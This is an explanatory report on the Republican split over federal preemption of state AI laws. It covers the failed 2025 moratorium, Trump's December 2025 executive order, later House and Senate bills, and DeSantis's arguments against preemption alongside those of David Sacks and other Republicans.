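# Ron DeSantis and the Republican split over federal preemption of AI laws

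## What federal preemption of AI laws means and how it was attempted

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. State legislatures have written most of the existing rules, including those on chatbots, deepfakes, automated hiring decisions and the safety practices of large AI developers. Since 2025, President Donald Trump, his advisers and many Republicans in Congress have tried to block these state rules. Other Republicans have sided with the states, and Florida Governor Ron DeSantis has become one of the best known.

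Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Supporters want to use it to end what they call a patchwork, in which companies face different AI rules in each state. Opponents use the term "AI amnesty" for preemption that would remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

### Who can displace a state law

Congress has the clearest power to preempt state laws. The Supremacy Clause makes valid federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land", so they override state laws that contradict them. Sometimes Congress specifies which state laws it is blocking. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, for example, barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access, at first for three years and later permanently. The first proposals to preempt state AI laws were moratoriums, or bans with a time limit.

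Courts can also find implied preemption when nobody could obey both the federal and state laws, when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do, or when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. Congress can also choose how much state law to preempt. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling bars them from requiring more than the federal rule does.

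A president cannot preempt state law alone. An executive order binds executive branch officials, not state legislatures. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure. A president can send government lawyers to court, ask agencies to write rules, and tell officials to attach conditions to federal money. Each route has limits. For example, an agency's rule can preempt state law only within the authority that Congress gave the agency.

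In court, the federal government can argue that a state law conflicts with existing federal law. It can also invoke the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that judges inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce. The doctrine bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate commerce, even where Congress has not legislated. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), however, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Effects outside the state were not enough to invalidate the law, so a challenger to a state AI law that treats local and outside companies alike would have to show more.

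Conditions on federal money differ from preemption because the state consents to them. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, provided that the condition was clear, related to the purpose of the money and not coercive. Such conditions can stop a state from enforcing its own laws, as a recent case outside AI shows. Dayen (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that the administration offered California $1.42 billion to extend broadband, on the condition that the state not enforce its own standards for broadband affordability and reliability for 14 years. The laws would not be repealed, but nobody could use them against the providers that received the funds.

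### Two failed attempts in Congress, 2025

The House of Representatives made the first serious attempt. On May 22, 2025, it passed Trump's budget bill by 215 to 214, with a clause that barred states and localities from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems for ten years. The clause exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It contained no federal AI rules to replace the state laws.

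Because the moratorium was in a budget bill, the Senate could pass it with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs. Senate rules exclude provisions from such bills if they have no real effect on the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a funding condition. He tied it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet service. His version added $500 million to the program, and states that wanted a share of that money would have to hold off on regulating AI. Senators argued over whether the wording also put the older broadband money at risk.

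Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then agreed on a shorter, softer version, but Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later. In the early hours of July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The count somewhat exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once the compromise had collapsed. Still, no senator was willing to fight for it by then, and Trump signed the budget bill without it.

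Republican leaders tried again in the autumn. By November 19, they were circulating new language against the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to put it into the defense authorization bill, which attracts proposals that might fail by themselves because Congress passes it every year. Trump publicly supported the effort, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded in early December that the language would not go into the defense bill, and Congress passed the bill without it.

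### The December 2025 order

Trump turned to executive action on December 11, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated policy is to sustain American "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Most of its sections assign a task to a particular official.

The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws inconsistent with that policy. The order suggests two grounds for these challenges, the dormant Commerce Clause and conflict with existing federal regulations. It also covers laws that are "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment", which LawAI, a legal research group, reads as letting the task force use any other legal argument it can find.

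The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The secretary also had to identify laws for the task force to challenge. Listing a law has no legal effect in itself. The law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that a state law stays enforceable until a court blocks it.

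The list matters more for funding, because the order requires the Commerce Department to declare states with listed laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid for building its networks. A second, broader provision requires every federal agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it may make them conditional on states either passing no conflicting AI law or, if they already have one, signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. These terms are much like the bargain over California's broadband rules.

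Trump also gave tasks to two independent regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when federal law on deception preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC's 90-day period starts only when the Commerce Department publishes its list.

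The last task was for two presidential advisers, including David Sacks, the special advisor for AI and crypto, to draft a recommendation that Congress pass a statute preempting conflicting state laws. The recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The advisers could exempt other topics too.

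Those exceptions limit only what the advisers may ask Congress for. The order's sections on the task force, the Commerce list and funding contain no exceptions for child safety or anything else. A state could therefore face a federal lawsuit or lose a grant over a child-safety law for chatbots, even if the president's request to Congress exempted that law. The order doesn't forbid such a suit, so whether to bring one is a policy decision for the Justice Department.

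### Back to Congress, 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House released a framework asking Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and replace them with a national standard. The four-page framework left Congress to write the bill, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described it as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It differed from the 2025 moratorium in duration, scope and what it offered in return. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and for three years states could neither write nor enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models".

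The draft's reach depends largely on the word "development". Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, explained the draft's limits in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026). States would keep their laws of general applicability and their laws on what happens after a model is built, including its distribution, sale and use. On that reading, a state could not tell a company how to test a model during training, but could regulate a chatbot service that offers the model to children. The line between development and what follows will not always be obvious, since a rule about a finished product can force a company to change how it builds it.

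Despite these concessions, a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and its co-chair Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, denounced any effort to preempt the states. On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin among the cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place state rules covering minors, businesses that deploy AI and state procurement.

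### Where things stood in December 2026

Congress has passed no statute preempting state AI laws. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Democrats then won the House in the November midterms. On November 19, Trahan called for turning the FRONTIER Act's preemption into a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would stand. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill will go before the new House in January rewritten in that direction, which is close to the opposite of what the White House requested.

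The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline, and on June 22 Jung wrote for WLF that it had still published neither the list nor the broadband notice. There is no sign that the list appeared afterwards. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the year's main federal moves included an executive order, a framework and a proposed FTC statement, but not the list. Without a list, the order's BEAD penalty cannot apply to any state, and the FCC's time to act has not begun.

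Still, the broadband money has been stuck for much of this time. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that about $20 billion was on hold at the end of June pending federal guidance. The responsible agency issued a new policy notice around the start of September, and state officials had mixed reactions. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that at the end of that month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of their funds. A state that wants its share has reason to be careful, even though no one has formally declared it ineligible.

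The FTC acted late and tentatively, voting 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed statement. Under that statement, a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act would be preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal scheme. Colorado had already repealed that act by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

Only the Justice Department met its deadline, forming the task force on January 9. On April 9, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 act, which was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Jung wrote that the court "fully blocked enforcement" three days later and counted this as the task force's first win, but Broadband Breakfast reported that Colorado rewrote its law before any court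 ruled on the suits. The judge's order probably put the agreed pause into effect without deciding whether the law was valid, which would make both accounts true. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement, so the case set no precedent that the department could use against other states.

In August the department sided with xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest instead of suing. Such a statement gives the federal government's view of someone else's case. Colorado and Minnesota both have Democratic governors.

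Trump's remarks on regulating AI in November 2026 were mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in "Trump says AI risks can be managed". On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's "Trump warns against robust regulations".

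## DeSantis's case against preemption and the administration's answer

DeSantis first objected to preemption in June 2025, when the ten-year moratorium was before the Senate. Turner's *Taking Issue with 'Tech Overlords'* reported that criticism and his warning the next month that "we can't just turn the reins over to a bunch of tech overlords". He made a fuller argument on X on November 18, the day Trump called for one federal standard. In the post, which Quinlan quoted, he wrote that taking AI regulation away from the states would be "a subsidy to Big Tech" and would stop them from protecting people against the censorship of political speech, AI applications that prey on children, violations of intellectual property, and data centers' demands on power and water. He also thought voters should be able to steer so large a change through self-government, and he called the plan "federal government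 overreach".

David Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto adviser, presented much of the administration's public case, chiefly in a long post on X on December 8 and a radio interview on December 16. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had once been DeSantis's ally. He backed DeSantis for president and asked his friend Elon Musk to host the campaign's launch on Twitter, according to *What does Trump’s AI czar want?*. Sacks moderated the event in May 2023. *Twitter promises to ‘keep experimenting’ with Spaces* (Li, 2023) reported that more than 500,000 people waited over 20 minutes for it to start, and that it worked only after a switch from Musk's account to Sacks's. By February 2026 Sacks was lobbying against DeSantis's AI proposals in Florida, according to NBC News' *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis leans into AI skepticism*.

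Sacks left the adviser's post in late March 2026 but remained a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Fortune (2026) reported that in May he called Trump and helped stop an AI executive order that the president was about to sign.

### What a president can do alone

On December 8, three days before Trump signed the December 2025 order, DeSantis posted that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", but that Congress could. Northey and Clark (2025) quoted the post in *Trump goes to war with states over AI*, alongside two law professors who took a similar view. At Florida Atlantic University on December 15, DeSantis said that preemption requires Congress to legislate under its Article I powers (Fox Business, *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order*).

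DeSantis is right, and Sacks agreed. In a December 16 radio interview, transcribed in Hugh Hewitt's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025), Sacks called the order "more of a roadmap to the preemption" and said that the administration would still need a law from Congress. They disagree over how much the federal government can do to the states before such a law exists.

The administration can sue states over their AI laws. Sacks told Hewitt that the Justice Department already had this power and that the order only organized its use. He promised to be selective and named the First Amendment and interstate commerce as the best grounds. DeSantis doubted that Florida's proposals would prompt a dormant Commerce Clause suit. If one came, he expected to win because Florida would be acting within its "10th Amendment rights", Orlando Weekly reported.

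The Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government, is a weak defense here. If a state law violates the Commerce Clause, the state never had the power to pass it. DeSantis has a better argument in the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on California's pork law, since a chatbot law can treat Florida and out-of-state companies alike.

A First Amendment suit may be the greater danger for Florida. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned social media laws in Florida and Texas, the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech. An AI company could argue that the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's answers.

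The federal government can also attach conditions to grants. DeSantis's Article I argument is weaker here because a state that takes the money accepts the terms. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Northey and Clark that a president cannot unilaterally change those terms later, but this objection applies more to existing grants than to new ones. Legal experts also told Northey and Clark that the threat of lawsuits and lost funds could discourage states from legislating. Any such effect was limited, since Levy (2026) found six months later that states were increasingly regulating AI.

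DeSantis probably worried too little about the order's effect on state child safety laws. On December 15 he said of its drafters, "They say it doesn't prevent child safety", according to The Capitolist. Sacks similarly told Hewitt that the order lists areas where the administration will not challenge states, including child safety and local decisions on data centers. But those exceptions limit only the order's request to Congress, not the Justice Department.

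States therefore depend on a political promise. The White House repeated it in the Washington Examiner's *Trump and DeSantis lock horns in GOP split over AI*, where an official said the White House "has never told a State that it cannot enact child safety protections". In August, the department supported xAI's case against Minnesota's "nudify" ban. This suggests that the administration may read "child safety" narrowly, though it does not clearly break the promise, because the ban also protects adults.

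### "AI amnesty" and the question of jurisdiction

DeSantis's second complaint would apply even if Congress itself preempted state laws. In his December 8 posts, he wrote that Congress had not proposed "any coherent regulatory scheme" and "just wanted to block states from doing anything for 10 years", which he called "an AI amnesty". A few days earlier, he had objected that a ten-year moratorium would stop Florida from "enacting important protections for individuals, children and families", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal*. This is a fair description of the moratorium that the House passed.

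Sacks rejected the label the same day, writing that Trump's plan was neither an "AI amnesty" nor an "AI moratorium" but an attempt to settle "a question of jurisdiction", according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025). He argued that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it to customers over national networks. In his view, that is "clearly interstate commerce", which the Constitution's framers meant the federal government to regulate. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group, presented the post as a response to worries like DeSantis's, but the passages it quoted do not name him.

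This is a strong argument that Congress may regulate AI, and DeSantis accepts that conclusion, but it does not show that states must wait for Congress. States regulate many products that cross their borders, and they may continue to do so until a federal statute displaces their rules or a court finds an undue burden on commerce. Sacks's point also leaves open which rules would protect a Florida teenager between the start of preemption and the day Congress writes a replacement.

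Other supporters of preemption deny that there would be a gap. A September 2025 op-ed in Your Observer, a Florida newspaper, criticized DeSantis by name and argued that the state should simply enforce the laws it has. It pointed out that Congress's moratorium had exempted general laws. Fraud law still applies to a company that defrauds its customers with a chatbot, and discrimination law still applies to a landlord who discriminates by algorithm. Sacks told Hewitt that he leaned toward a similar approach at the federal level, in which existing agencies would handle AI in their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would oversee its use in drug development. He added that the administration had not decided.

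General laws cover a lot, but they are less useful when a legislature wants a duty that makes sense only for AI, such as giving parents control over a child's conversations with a chatbot. It is also hard to know in advance which laws would survive. LawAI found no cases that did much to clarify what "generally applicable" would mean for AI preemption, and expected that courts might take years to settle the question. Until then, a company could contest even an old consumer protection law when a state applied it to a chatbot.

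Sacks offered a more specific assurance with his four Cs: child safety, communities, creators and censorship. These nearly match the four concerns in DeSantis's November 18 post, although nothing shows that Sacks took them from there. The two men are close on two of the four. Sacks said that states could still protect children and that communities could still refuse a data center, and DeSantis also wants local governments to be able to refuse one.

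Sacks would leave creator protections and censorship to the federal government. Copyright is already federal law, and he argued that the federal government could prevent censorship better than the states could. Copyright addresses only part of DeSantis's concern about intellectual property, since it does not generally protect a person's name, face or voice, which the Florida AI Bill of Rights would cover. Florida would also have to trust future administrations on censorship. MRC Free Speech America reported a fear in some states that a later Democratic administration could use a single federal AI rule against conservatives.

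Sacks's own views make the word "amnesty" harder to dismiss. In May 2026, Fortune described him as believing that any federal regulation would harm American innovation. Someone can believe that and still sincerely think AI belongs under federal jurisdiction. But if the federal government takes over AI regulation and then writes few rules, companies get roughly the amnesty DeSantis describes.

Preemption also has organized support outside the administration. On January 28, 2026, more than 40 groups signed a letter to Congress, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), from the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity. The other signatories included Grover Norquist's Americans for Tax Reform, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Florida's James Madison Institute. Several, including NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association, are trade groups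 with technology companies as members, so the coalition is not entirely independent of the industry.

The groups asked Congress to preempt "certain" state AI laws temporarily while it worked on a lasting national framework. Existing laws would apply in the meantime, and a time limit would keep Congress from setting permanent rules before anyone understood the technology. The proposal is more modest than the House moratorium, but it still puts preemption before the framework, which is the order DeSantis objects to. A deadline would give Congress a reason to act, but in their letter the groups proposed no length for the pause and no minimum federal protections during it.

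### California's power over everyone else

Sacks's best argument to Republicans was about California. He told Hewitt that almost all the major AI companies are there, so they must obey California's laws, which become in practice the national standard. A conservative state can keep its own powers and still have its residents use products shaped by those laws. By this argument, Florida gives up little by accepting preemption, because it was never going to set the rules for these companies. Sacks called Trump the only elected official who could protect Republican states from what California would do.

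In his December 8 post, DeSantis criticized Colorado, California and Illinois for making developers liable when their models contribute to "algorithmic discrimination", which can include unintended disparate effects on a protected group. He connected such rules to Google's Gemini model, whose image generator had depicted George Washington as Black in 2024. He wrote that Republican states might want to protect conservatives from bias but would have "limited effectiveness" while Democratic states held the most market power.

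Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument in February 2026. He told Fox News that some standard would eventually prevail and that the worst result would be for "far left California" to control AI regulation, NBC News reported. The free-market coalition argued that a few states could set national policy for people who had no vote in them.

DeSantis had replied to this argument on December 15, attributing it to Congress instead of Sacks. He didn't want "woke" AI rules from California either, he said, but "that's not a reason to take away Florida's rights". He added that technology companies had a "muscle memory" for being woke and did not "need California to tell them", Orlando Weekly reported. If that is true, blocking California's laws would not make the products neutral, and Florida would lose a way to correct them.

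This is a reasonable point about rights, but it does not solve Sacks's practical problem. Florida cannot repeal a California law, and Florida's own statutes do not stop a company from designing one national product around California's rules. Only Congress or the courts can address that.

Still, the problem Sacks described calls for a narrower remedy than the moratorium the House passed. Congress could stop states from regulating how companies develop models, where one state's rule is most likely to affect every user. It could let each state regulate how companies offer chatbots to children within its borders. The moratorium would have blocked both kinds of law.

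Sacks also warned of the opposite problem, a patchwork of state laws. He counted more than 1,200 state AI bills and over 100 enacted measures, and he predicted "50 different AI models for 50 different states". He told Hewitt that S.B. 53, California's 2025 law on reporting by AI developers, was burdensome on its own and would be far worse if every state wrote its own version with different definitions and deadlines. He said large companies could pay for that work but start-ups would struggle. The coalition added that consumers would bear some of the cost through higher prices.

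The two warnings are hard to reconcile, because companies would mostly follow one set of rules if California's law became the national standard, while no single state would be in charge if 50 states enforced incompatible rules. Each warning can still be true of different laws. Where one state's rule is simply the strictest, a company can follow it everywhere, but where reporting forms and deadlines differ, it has to meet each state's requirements separately. The number of bills doesn't show how often either happens, since most bills never pass and many of those that do concern narrow matters such as deepfakes.

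S.B. 53 is also a poor example of a law that hurts start-ups, because its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Colorado's 2024 act was a better example, because it covered many businesses that merely used AI in decisions such as hiring. Trump exaggerated the burden further when he said that companies might need "50 different approvals from 50 different states" (quoted by Northey and Clark). None of the laws that Sacks named requires a company to get a state's approval before releasing a model.

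### The race with China

The administration's most urgent argument is that state laws could make the United States lose its lead in AI. Trump wrote on November 18 that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us". Sacks told Hewitt that a lost lead would be hard to recover because developers build on the most popular platform, which attracts more users and then more developers, until everyone finds it difficult to leave. If China built the largest such network, he said, the world would adopt Chinese technology and Chinese values with it. He also expected AI to guide drones and missile defenses, so falling behind would put the United States at a military disadvantage.

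In this argument, state regulation takes money and attention from start-ups that might build the next products, and it delays companies while their Chinese rivals keep going. Sacks blamed attitudes as well as laws. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he cited Stanford research in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI more beneficial than harmful.

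DeSantis instead asks what Americans would get from winning. On December 4 he mocked the idea that the right policy was to give Big Tech "whatever they want", in remarks quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Florida’s DeSantis Proposes New AI Safeguards on Privacy, Minors* (2025). In February he said that some people almost relished the prospect of AI displacing human beings and running society, and added "Count me out on that", according to NBC News. He also worries about foreign AI as a product, and Orlando Weekly listed Americans' use of foreign-owned models among the dangers he had raised.

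None of this refutes the argument about China. If state laws slowed American companies enough to lose the AI race to China, Florida's protections would be worth less, because residents might end up using Chinese models that the state would find even harder to control.

The argument is weakest in its assumption that state laws hold back the leading developers. Neither Trump nor Sacks has estimated how much time or money those developers lose to state laws. Both said in December 2025 that the United States was ahead, and by Sacks's count states had enacted more than 100 measures by then. Those laws may have been too new to do much damage, and a hundred more could matter. But a disclosure rule for companion chatbots is unlikely to decide who builds the strongest model. The argument is stronger against state rules on training and releasing the largest models, which are not the main subject of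 DeSantis's proposals.

### A "sensible federal framework"

On June 11, 2026, DeSantis responded to a Politico report that the White House and its allies in Congress had met to look for ways to revive preemption, possibly by attaching it to an online safety bill. He wrote that preempting the states "without enacting a sensible federal framework" would be "just an amnesty for Big Tech", in a post quoted in Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026). This implies that he could accept preemption if it came with such a framework.

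The White House framework of March 20 and the draft Great American AI Act, which had appeared a week before his post, were both possible versions of that bargain. He mentioned neither in the post and did not define "sensible", so his earlier complaints are the best available way to judge whether either would qualify.

By that test, the White House framework does better than the 2025 moratorium. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reported that it paired preemption with new protections for children, intellectual property and energy costs, three of the four concerns in DeSantis's November post. Its ban on government intervention in AI content addresses the fourth, censorship, at least by the government. DeSantis also worries about censorship by the companies, and the ban might even stop Florida from acting against that.

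Enforcement is the larger difficulty. The framework would shield developers from lawsuits, preempt state laws on their liability and create no new federal regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged harm to consumers, and the shield could block such cases, depending on how Congress wrote it. DeSantis, who objects to amnesty for technology companies, would have good reason to reject such a provision, whatever protections came with it.

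The Great American AI Act comes closer to answering DeSantis's case because it pairs a narrower, three-year preemption with federal duties on large developers. Florida could still regulate what chatbots offer to children, how companies use personal data and where they build data centers. It could not regulate how developers train models, but most of what DeSantis wants does not require that power. On his published reasons alone, he would struggle to call this draft an amnesty. He could still object that its federal duties concern catastrophic risks and do little about the harms to families that he talks about most.

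## The other Republican opponents and how they differ from DeSantis

DeSantis criticized the moratorium in June 2025, but other Republicans organized the fight that defeated it. They agreed with him that Congress should not block state AI laws without offering rules of its own, but disagreed about what should happen once Congress offered them.

### Sanders, Cox and the 17 governors

On June 27, 2025, Republican governors from 17 states wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson, asking them to strip the moratorium from Trump's budget bill. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, led the group. The governors argued that states had already passed sensible protections, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's rule that companies disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. The moratorium would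 block such laws for ten years while everyone waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress". The governors also complained that Congress was "burying" such a large change in a budget bill without a proper public debate.

They took care not to criticize Trump. They called his bill "a win for the American people", endorsed his "vision of American AI dominance" and accepted that AI was the next front in industrial competition with China. They described the moratorium as "one small portion" of a very strong bill and said Congress had added it.

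The signers were the governors of Alabama, Alaska, Arkansas, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming. DeSantis and Greg Abbott of Texas did not sign, although Abbott had just signed a broad AI law that the moratorium threatened.

Sanders had her own laws to defend. That year she had signed acts on AI and intellectual property, the use of a person's likeness without consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to her office's *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed*. In June she said the budget bill could not include a provision that "strips states of their right to regulate AI". She objected again in November, when Republican leaders tried to use the defense bill to preempt state AI laws.

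By December 2 her tone had changed. When asked about that second attempt, her office said that Sanders "supports President Trump's leadership to unleash American AI dominance" and looked forward to working with his administration to beat China and protect Americans, according to *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025). The office did not mention states' rights, but it did not endorse preemption either, and she had little need to fight the attempt because it was already failing. Still, TIME's *How Trump's Bid to Crush State AI Laws Splits His Own Party* listed DeSantis and Utah's Spencer Cox, but not Sanders, among the Republican governors who had objected to the December 2025 order.

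Cox, who had signed the June letter, tried to influence the order before Trump issued it. He called for an alternative that would protect both children and American competitiveness, but the final order did not reflect his proposal, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*. DeSantis instead challenged the order's legal force.

### Hawley wants Congress to do more

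Josh Hawley of Missouri was one of the moratorium's most determined opponents in the Senate, along with Marsha Blackburn, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. The Texas Tribune reported that Hawley signed Blackburn's letter of protest to Thune. He also promised on former Trump aide Steve Bannon's podcast that he and his allies would introduce another bill to remove the moratorium if it stayed in the budget bill.

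Hawley objects that Congress wants to stop the states from regulating AI without first restraining the companies. Unlike DeSantis, he has never based his case mainly on the states. When the attempt to add preemption to the defense bill failed in December 2025, he told Fox News that he agreed with people who wanted Congress to create one standard, and added, "we can start by banning chat bots for minors".

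Hawley's bills would restrict AI companies considerably. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) listed proposals to bar companies from training models on copyrighted works, make them disclose layoffs caused by AI, restrict their work with China and limit minors' access to chatbots. In the fall of 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act. According to Fortune (2026), the bill would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment before deployment. That requirement is stricter than the reporting rules in California's S.B. 53, which Sacks considered burdensome.

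Hawley held to this position in 2026. In September he and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By early October Politico was describing his "populist push" as a source of division between Trump and one of his staunch allies, according to Raw Story's summary, *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

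Not every Republican critic of the moratorium wanted federal rules instead. Senator John Cornyn of Texas worried about how the moratorium would affect his state's new law, but he told The Texas Tribune that he doubted Congress could write anything that would keep up with the technology.

### Blackburn's deal with Cruz

Blackburn's opposition was less straightforward. In June 2025 she planned an amendment to remove the moratorium, but on June 29 she reached a compromise with Ted Cruz. The compromise cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on a person's name, image and likeness. Axios (2025) reported that she was "pleased" with the change and dropped her amendment. The likeness exemption mattered in Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

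The exemption applied only if a state law in one of the protected categories did not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The privacy group EPIC (2025) warned that states arguably still could not enforce laws like the ELVIS Act. This fear was reasonable, because a law against cloning a singer's voice burdens a company that sells voice cloning, and it was unclear how much burden would be too much. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, a commentary for the free-market think tank R Street, dismissed that reading and predicted the opposite problem, that states would disguise AI rules as general laws to escape the pause.

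Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day after making it. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) printed her full statement, which set a condition for accepting preemption later. She said Congress could not block the states until it passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework". The Kids Online Safety Act would require online platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that minors use. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in offering the amendment that the Senate passed 99 to 1.

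A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn (2025) added the NO FAKES Act to her conditions. That bill would give people a federal right against digital replicas of their voice or likeness. She also thought that states should respond first and that Congress should, if necessary, turn the best of their approaches into national standards. So even as she won a victory for the states, she expected Congress to displace some of their laws.

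### Which state laws Blackburn's own bill would preempt

After Trump signed the December 2025 order, Blackburn said she would work with him on the federal framework it called for. Her office published an outline of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on December 19 and a 291-page discussion draft on March 18, 2026. The name is an acronym, and the full title includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". She promised "one federal rulebook" in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

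The rulebook would be demanding. Chatbot developers would owe their users a duty of care, and injured people could sue them, as could federal and state attorneys general. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. According to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), the draft would also declare that training AI on copyrighted works without permission is not fair use, a question the White House wanted to leave to the courts. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part in a federal evaluation program before deploying them, much as Hawley had proposed.

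The draft would preempt far fewer state laws than its name suggests. It has no general ban on state AI laws, and it expressly leaves alone every "generally applicable law". Preemption comes only through individual parts of the bill:

- **Children's online safety.** A state law would fall only where it directly conflicts with the federal standard. States could still give minors more protection than the bill does, as the law firm Steptoe explained.
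- **Digital replicas.** The December outline, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, would "largely preempt" state laws on this subject. The summary of the March draft omits that phrase, but the draft still contains the NO FAKES Act, so some preemption probably remains.
- **Catastrophic risk.** In December Blackburn proposed to preempt state laws on how developers of the most powerful models manage such risks, which would have covered much of S.B. 53. That section is missing from the March *Section-by-Section*.

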